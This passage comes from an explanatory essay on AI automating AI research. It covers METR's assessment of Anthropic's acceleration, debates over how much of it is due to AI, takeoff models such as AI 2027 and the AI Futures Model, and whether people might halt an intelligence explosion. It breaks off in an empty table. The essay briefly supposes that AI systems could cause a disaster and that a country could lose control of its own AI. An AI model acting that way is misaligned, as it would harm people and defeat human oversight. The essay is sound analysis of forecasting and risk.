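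METR decided what to conclude, but Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers go faster. Readers can therefore see that METR had, for example, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but they can't see the estimates or details themselves. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

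Even with these gaps, the assessment is unusual. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves.

### How much faster

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index and partly on evidence that isn't public. The table lists the published estimates.

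| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private risk report, August | 1.97 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

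The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Since the index has no natural scale, "twice as fast" depends partly on how its points are spaced.

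METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Of these, only the first would count against the headline figure. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

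Data from unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump at the model Mythos, with the same trend before and after. The faster pace continued in the internal models, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

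Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of that report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method,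 which is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the published evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is the weakest part of the assessment. A benchmark curve can show that progress sped up, but attributing the speedup to AI requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody has observed. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for the attribution are among the redacted material.

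The available evidence is mixed. METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the change was due to AI, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

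Progress in AI capabilities has also sped up before without much help from automated research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures that began around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The likely cause was therefore a new training method. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024 and already includes much of that faster progress, which makes a further doubling more impressive. But faster progress is poor evidence for a feedback loop unless something else points to the cause.

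The most specific objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which leaves experiments as a possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

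(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles research compute in response, 55 per cent of the gain comes from labour and 45 per cent from compute. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by labour's 55 per cent gives AI a 44 per cent share of the gain. If the pace doubled, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.4 times, compared with the 1.8 times implied by METR's figure.

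The calculation assumes that extra compute costs no more than the compute the company already has. But Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers, so it may have added less compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, AI's share returns to 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute it added or at what cost.

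Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too, and 80 per cent could still be right as an explanation of why Anthropic sped up. But a software intelligence explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips, so the relevant figure there is AI's direct share.

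The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI helps each researcher. Cotra argues that AI must multiply researchers' productivity by far more than two. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute grew at its old rate, algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experimental compute also grew at its old rate and matters as much as labour, labour had to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas have since become harder to find.

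In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This agrees with Cotra's figure but supports it less than it seems to, because METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and speed at one's own work isn't the same as research productivity. Tadepalli's point also affects Cotra's figure. If research compute rose in step with effective labour, each had to rise only two- to threefold to produce the same acceleration, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

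### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

In a paper published seven weeks before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop has only about 60 per cent of the required strength. By their estimate, each point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, compared with the required 15 per cent. This seems at first to conflict with progress at twice the old rate.

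The two findings are compatible because a weak loop still amplifies growth that comes from outside. Anthropic was hiring people and adding chips throughout the period. Suppose that these outside inputs would keep algorithmic efficiency growing at a steady rate without any help from AI, and let s be the strength of the loop, with the threshold at 1. In the Jones model, the help from AI eventually multiplies that rate by

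1 / (1 − s)

A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of progress in the long run, and the pace then stays at that level. If hiring and chip purchases stopped, progress would slow.

The table shows how long this takes if the loop switches on suddenly and outside inputs triple every year, with r at 1 and λ at 0.6. The figures are the pace of algorithmic progress relative to the pace without AI.

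| Strength of the loop | After one year | After three years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 7.2 | rises without limit |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | no finite value | infinite after 2.7 years |

After one year, every row lies within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. One year of data from a single company therefore can't show whether a loop will settle down or run away, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. METR's central figure is closer to the lower rows. But the model leaves out the sudden rise in productivity that a new tool can bring, and METR believes that causes other than AI started the acceleration.

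The loop also seems to be getting stronger, and the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the tools changed a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although the analysis behind that is mostly redacted too.

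A direct estimate would come from giving researchers models of different ability and comparing how much they get done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

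The implication for the loop depends on the gap between the two models on Epoch's index. If the gap is about four points, a factor of 1.8 works out to 15 per cent per point, which is the threshold. If it is seven points, the figure is 9 per cent, and if it is ten, 6 per cent. The pilot covered only one task with an easily measured result, whereas research also involves deciding which scripts are worth speeding up. Still, its method is clearly better than asking people how productive they feel.

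### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 AI carried out 26 per cent of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision from people, up from 1 per cent in March.

This is a large rise for five months, but it doesn't directly show how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and had no effect on the rest, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest. It could also be smaller, because companies will hand over the easiest work first, and a percentage of all work counts a routine data check the same as an important idea. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers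 described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what the figure would imply if the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones. Under that assumption, each of several standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, because AI can write longer code than a person would for the same task.

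Surveys give lower figures than the Slack polls. In a May survey by METR (2026), people typically estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, although they thought they were three times as fast. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Speed would rise more than value if people used AI partly for tasks that were not worth doing before.

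METR has reservations about all such surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that answers to similar surveys were badly calibrated. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do the whole job. METR's own findings in October look much like such an acceleration.

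Experiments have the opposite bias. METR runs trials that compare how quickly software developers finish tasks with and without AI, and in February it reported that the results probably underestimated the speedup (METR, 2026). Developers who expected a lot from AI had become less willing to take part, or to submit the tasks where it would help most, because they might have to work without it. METR expected this problem to grow as the tools improve.

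### Time horizons, training loss and compute

The measurements described so far concern people who work with AI, but others assess the systems themselves. In their update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's mainly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best systems had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or outperform the skilled people METR tested.

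A 27-hour horizon covers many of the tasks in a research project, so AI could plausibly speed up a company's experiments a great deal. But the figures are for tasks that someone else chose and specified. Results were much weaker on the tasks in the same update that rely heavily on judgement, and Newsroom America describes choosing a new research direction as the kind of work that is hard to train for, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

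In November, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. METR used this data to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

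This is important because it comes from a second company and concerns pretraining, where many people expected the gains to run out. But loss doesn't measure capability directly, and nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves research ability. Loss also depends on training compute and data, not just algorithms. A sevenfold acceleration in loss improvements therefore doesn't show that research sped up sevenfold, and it shows even less about how much AI contributed.

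Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute these models used.

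If Kaplan is right, some estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too low, because a model that reached the same level with less compute must have had better algorithms. Faster growth in efficiency for the same research effort would also mean a higher r, which would make an explosion more likely. However, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may be using the chips it saves on final training runs for experiments, in which case the better algorithms also depended on compute. That possibility fits Tadepalli's account of the acceleration but doesn't confirm it.

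### More code and finished software

Research outside the AI companies gives a reason to doubt that more activity brings proportionately more results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Most of the extra work never reached a released product, perhaps because it was held up in testing and review or went into projects that nobody finished.

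*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so writing more code does not necessarily make it worse. But developers who are told to double a count can do so partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the study does not show that the firm's products improved twice as fast.

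Unlike these firms, an AI company writes much of its code only to run experiments, so an unreleased program may still show that an idea doesn't work. Extra code might therefore be more useful in research than in ordinary software, or it might be less useful, because an experiment that is quick to set up still has to wait for chips and for the run to finish. METR avoids this problem by measuring how fast the models improve, which is the company's final output. Its estimate, a factor of about two, is far below the eightfold rise in code and the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported.

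### What companies would need to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the three biggest gaps in the data:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies
- how R&D spending divides between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers
- how much AI contributes to research, for instance the share of technical advances that it produces

Anthropic has proposed measuring the share of R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These measures would partly fill the second and third gaps, but they leave out the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which the threshold depends on most. METR saw estimates of this growth at Anthropic but could not publish them.

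Data on how Anthropic divided its compute over time would do the most to settle the argument about attribution, because it would show whether the company expanded its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. METR had planned a related check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it partway through the assessment. Anthropic now says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If those evaluators can also publish what they see, other researchers could test an estimate like METR's 80 per cent. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argues that the missing details could show other companies how to go faster.

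## Models that forecast the date and size of an explosion

The growth equations show how fast progress would be under different assumptions about returns and delays. They don't give a date, and most start when human researchers are no longer needed. A takeoff model also covers the years before that. Its builders choose milestones, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming, and write equations for how one leads to the next. They give each unknown quantity a range of values and run the equations thousands of times, drawing new values for every run. If 300 of 1,000 runs reach superintelligence within a year of some milestone, the model gives that outcome a probability of 30 per cent. The percentage depends on the ranges the builders chose and can't account for mistakes in the equations.

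### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In an influential early example, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would find the change profitable and could make it within a year. Davidson's takeoff ends at roughly the human level, where Bostrom's starts. Davidson thought the earlier period mattered more, because AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work would already be worth about $10 trillion a year.

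The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let one chip do the work of ten, effective compute rises tenfold. Davidson guessed that training AI for all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for 20 per cent of them, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The length of the takeoff is the time companies take to increase effective compute by this factor.

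| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model with more bottlenecks, still no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of all the simulations | 3 |

Help from AI therefore shortens the takeoff from twelve years to five. The takeoff is even shorter in the median simulation, partly because some combinations of guesses are impossible. For example, if AI that can do everything is easy to train, the gap between it and weaker AI can't be very large. In the middle 80 per cent of simulations, the takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

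Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, or 2040 with his preferred settings. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures. Updating a few inputs moved the result about ten years earlier without any change to the equations. Davidson's model still leaves out training data and the delay between developing a system and using it.

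### How many years of progress in one

Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, but this was not the focus of his model. He and Tom Houlden took up the question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for Forethought. Their simulation starts when AI can replace all of a company's researchers, and it holds compute fixed. Its three main inputs are how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

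Davidson and Houlden expressed the results as years of AI progress at the recent rate, and assumed that software had accounted for half of that progress. They gave a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into one.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billionfold gain. The table shows how long these gains take in the Jones model when they have to come entirely from software, with the same exponents as in the earlier examples and no limit on how far software can improve.

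| Initial speed-up | r | Time for three years of progress | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.5 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 1 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 8 times | 0.67 | 19 months | 54 years |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 20 months | 26 months |
| 2 times | 1 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 6.5 years | 215 years |

For three years of progress, the initial speed-up matters as much as r. For ten years, r matters far more, and the limit on software may matter even more than r, since ten years of progress is impossible if algorithms can improve only a billionfold. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent figure for three years is therefore less sensitive to r, which is poorly measured, than their 20 per cent figure for ten years.

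The AI Futures Project objects that they measure every improvement as an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. It expects an explosion to come mainly from AI getting better at choosing research directions and experiments.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a leading company automates its own research during 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist by March 2027. For each later milestone, they first estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it with no AI assistance and no extra training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

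| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

A *superhuman AI researcher* does the job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. If the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold, growing by the same percentage with each year's worth of human work completed, then work that would take humans 19 years takes about three and a half months.

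Very little of this forecast is based on measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times as fast, and reduced this to a fivefold speed-up overall because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. The 25-fold figure relies mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about imaginary situations. For the last gap, the 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. As a result, the interval for the arrival of superintelligence starts in June 2027 and ends after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

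### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

In December 2025, the group replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which runs through three stages with one set of equations.

The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, which could replace a company's whole programming staff. The model projects METR's time horizons forward until they reach a length that the forecaster thinks would be enough for an automated coder. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

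In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher and people are no longer needed. This stage goes faster if AI already has fairly good taste when coding is automated, and slower if a shortage of compute for experiments limits the value of faster coding.

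The third stage is the explosion itself, if one occurs. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but further improvements become harder to find. The threshold for r compares the same two effects, with the number of researchers in place of taste. With Lifland's median values, the growing difficulty is the larger effect. If only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30 per cent less time. The doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. Growing compute and better coding can still lead to superintelligence when better taste alone can't. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

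| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Current time horizons and their growth | METR's measurements |
| Future growth of compute and staff | Past figures plus a judgement about how much growth will slow |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Data on how fast AI passed through the human range at other skills |
| Time horizon that amounts to automated coding | Judgement |
| How research ability translates into ability at everything else | A very rough conversion |

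The third row matters most for the explosion because the new estimate of how fast research taste improves accounts for most of the difference from the AI 2027 takeoff model. That estimate is based on real data about other skills, and research taste could improve much faster or slower than those skills did.

### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The new model initially pushed the group's forecasts later. With Lifland's median values, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, the rate of software progress also doubled and stayed doubled, however hard further improvements became. The old model also had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between the present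 and the superhuman coder. The other three years came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, a limit on compute for experiments, and new values for other inputs. The group said these modelling changes had affected its views more than any new evidence had.

The forecasts have become shorter with each update since then. The first three rows give median dates for an automated coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
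|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same |

In April, the main reason was that AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This second change was purely a judgement, and at one doubling every four months it brings the date forward by about six months.

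By August, the group had found an alternative to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple model based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that the gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, so the model forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

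The result depends heavily on today's uplift. A METR trial had found it to be as low as 1.04, which METR believed was too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other values, starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting at 4 gives autumn 2027. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, coding uplift and the growth of AI revenue all implied similar dates. They also added the time needed to train a new model, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation times would suggest.

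### How the 2025 predictions turned out

The AI 2027 scenario contained enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent after more data came in by July, and in August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

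OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. The 65 per cent figure is an average across categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. Either figure is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought far too fast, although predicting a company's revenue for one year is much easier than predicting an intelligence explosion.

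The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an explosion, was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. But in November they concluded that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

### One assessment and a large revision

The change followed METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (about 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

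They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, AI makes an unusually large contribution to research, so the later milestones also come early. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because this ruled out many of the fastest-growing futures.

Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. After weighing all of this, the authors each expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

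When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the world may be on one of the model's rare fast paths, or the model or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the measurement assumes the first explanation. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement is also uncertain, and much of the evidence behind it is redacted. Tadepalli calculates that AI's direct contribution was only about 1.4 times, which would have been less unlikely under the model.

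Most of the simpler extrapolations also use figures from Anthropic, such as its capability index, its staff's reports of their own productivity, and its estimates of how much research AI does, so they are not independent checks. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several methods will be wrong in the same direction. The case for shorter forecasts is strong, because progress was faster than expected by several measures, but the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

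### Criticisms of the models

The best-known criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by the blogger titotal, starts with the model that extended METR's time horizons. One version of that model assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, and this assumption can determine the answer almost by itself. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then takes less than 45 months in total, so the forecast is under four years whether automated coding needs a horizon of one month or a thousand years.

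The group makes this assumption because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. The assumption is also more plausible for very long tasks, because a system that can manage a hundred-year project probably has most of what it needs for a thousand-year one, while getting from one day to ten may require new skills. But this doesn't show when the curve starts to bend upwards. In December 2025, switching to a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. A doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030, so faster measured progress has made the disputed assumption less important.

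AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of the criticisms were useful in building the new model. The group has also admitted that a graph it published with AI 2027 did not show a path the model had produced. Such errors are a reason to make the ranges wider than the simulations suggest. Lifland had done so from the beginning, with a personal median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. He also allows for much slower progress than his median implies, and in August 2026 he still gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

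A more general objection is that these models make guesses look more precise than they are. The group answers that people who forecast without a model also rely on guesses, but keep them in their heads, where nobody can check them. The AI Futures Model was specific enough that, within a year, its builders could report that something they had considered very unlikely had happened, and publish the probability they had given it. Being able to check a forecast this way is an advantage, but it doesn't make the model's next predicted date reliable.

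### Other forecasts

AI researchers have given much later and very inconsistent dates in surveys. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every job. The two should arrive at nearly the same time, so the gap suggests that the respondents had not thought the question through.

Some economists expected AI to have little economic effect even without such a delay. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies would profitably use AI over ten years for tasks worth about 4.6 per cent of the economy, with average cost savings of about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of 0.66 per cent over the decade. On this estimate, AI would not reach the 20 per cent of tasks at which Davidson's takeoff begins. But the calculation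 uses figures from early studies of what AI could do, and it leaves out any feedback loop in which AI improves itself. It shows how small the effects would be if AI stayed much as it was in 2023, but AI has changed substantially since then.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, and also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, some because they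 had published on self-improvement and others because earlier participants recommended them. The interviews are therefore a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

Opinion moved a great deal in 2026. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible, partly because of METR's assessment but more because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

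Ord's doubts about AI's creativity extend to mathematics, but Patel argues that they matter less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory. He thinks a persistent search through known ideas could have produced the transformer two years earlier than people did. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this some support, since the transformer's advantage was already visible in small models. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the computation needed to test ideas. Checking a proof takes little, but if an AI researcher has to test thousands of training methods at large scale, it will soon run out of chips.

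According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano, previously the main defender of gradual takeoff, now also expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz thinks these views have shifted in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting to a single report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project puts the 2027 chance above one half, so their remaining disagreement is fairly small. By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether such a researcher exists, but the outcome will not fairly test either forecast if companies or governments slow development first.

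## Whether people or machines would decline to continue

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the words "absent defeaters", and the forecasts for 2027 are similarly conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development much. An intelligence explosion could therefore be technically possible and still not happen.

### Lack of means and lack of will

Chalmers assumes that anyone who is able to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A *situational defeater*, such as a world war or an energy shortage, makes the circumstances unfavourable. A *motivational defeater* makes the builders unwilling, or leads someone else to stop them by legal, financial or military means. Either kind could occur before human-level AI exists, or later, when the builders might be machines.

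Chalmers could not rule out a disaster, including one that AI systems themselves cause. He was less worried about resources. Most feedback loops in nature run out of something they need, such as energy, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably find ways to exploit more. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he gave little argument for this. One reason to agree is that an explosion would frighten people. Governments would have more reason to prevent it as it came to look more likely, whereas fear would not worsen a shortage of chips.

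He was not sure that anyone could keep up active prevention indefinitely. But even a five-year ban would make a forecast for 2027 wrong, although it would barely affect Chalmers's conclusion, which allows centuries.

### The argument from rivalry

Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Although AI+ created in the United States would also be risky, AI+ created in China, for example, would look far riskier to the United States.

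Whether this reasoning holds depends on how each country ranks the outcomes. A country that would rather win the race than have both sides stop will race whatever its rival does. But a country that fears losing control of its own AI might prefer that both stop. Salib (2024), a law professor, points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI development may then be a "stag hunt", a game in which each side stops if it expects the other to stop and races otherwise. The table gives made-up values for one of the countries.

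| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
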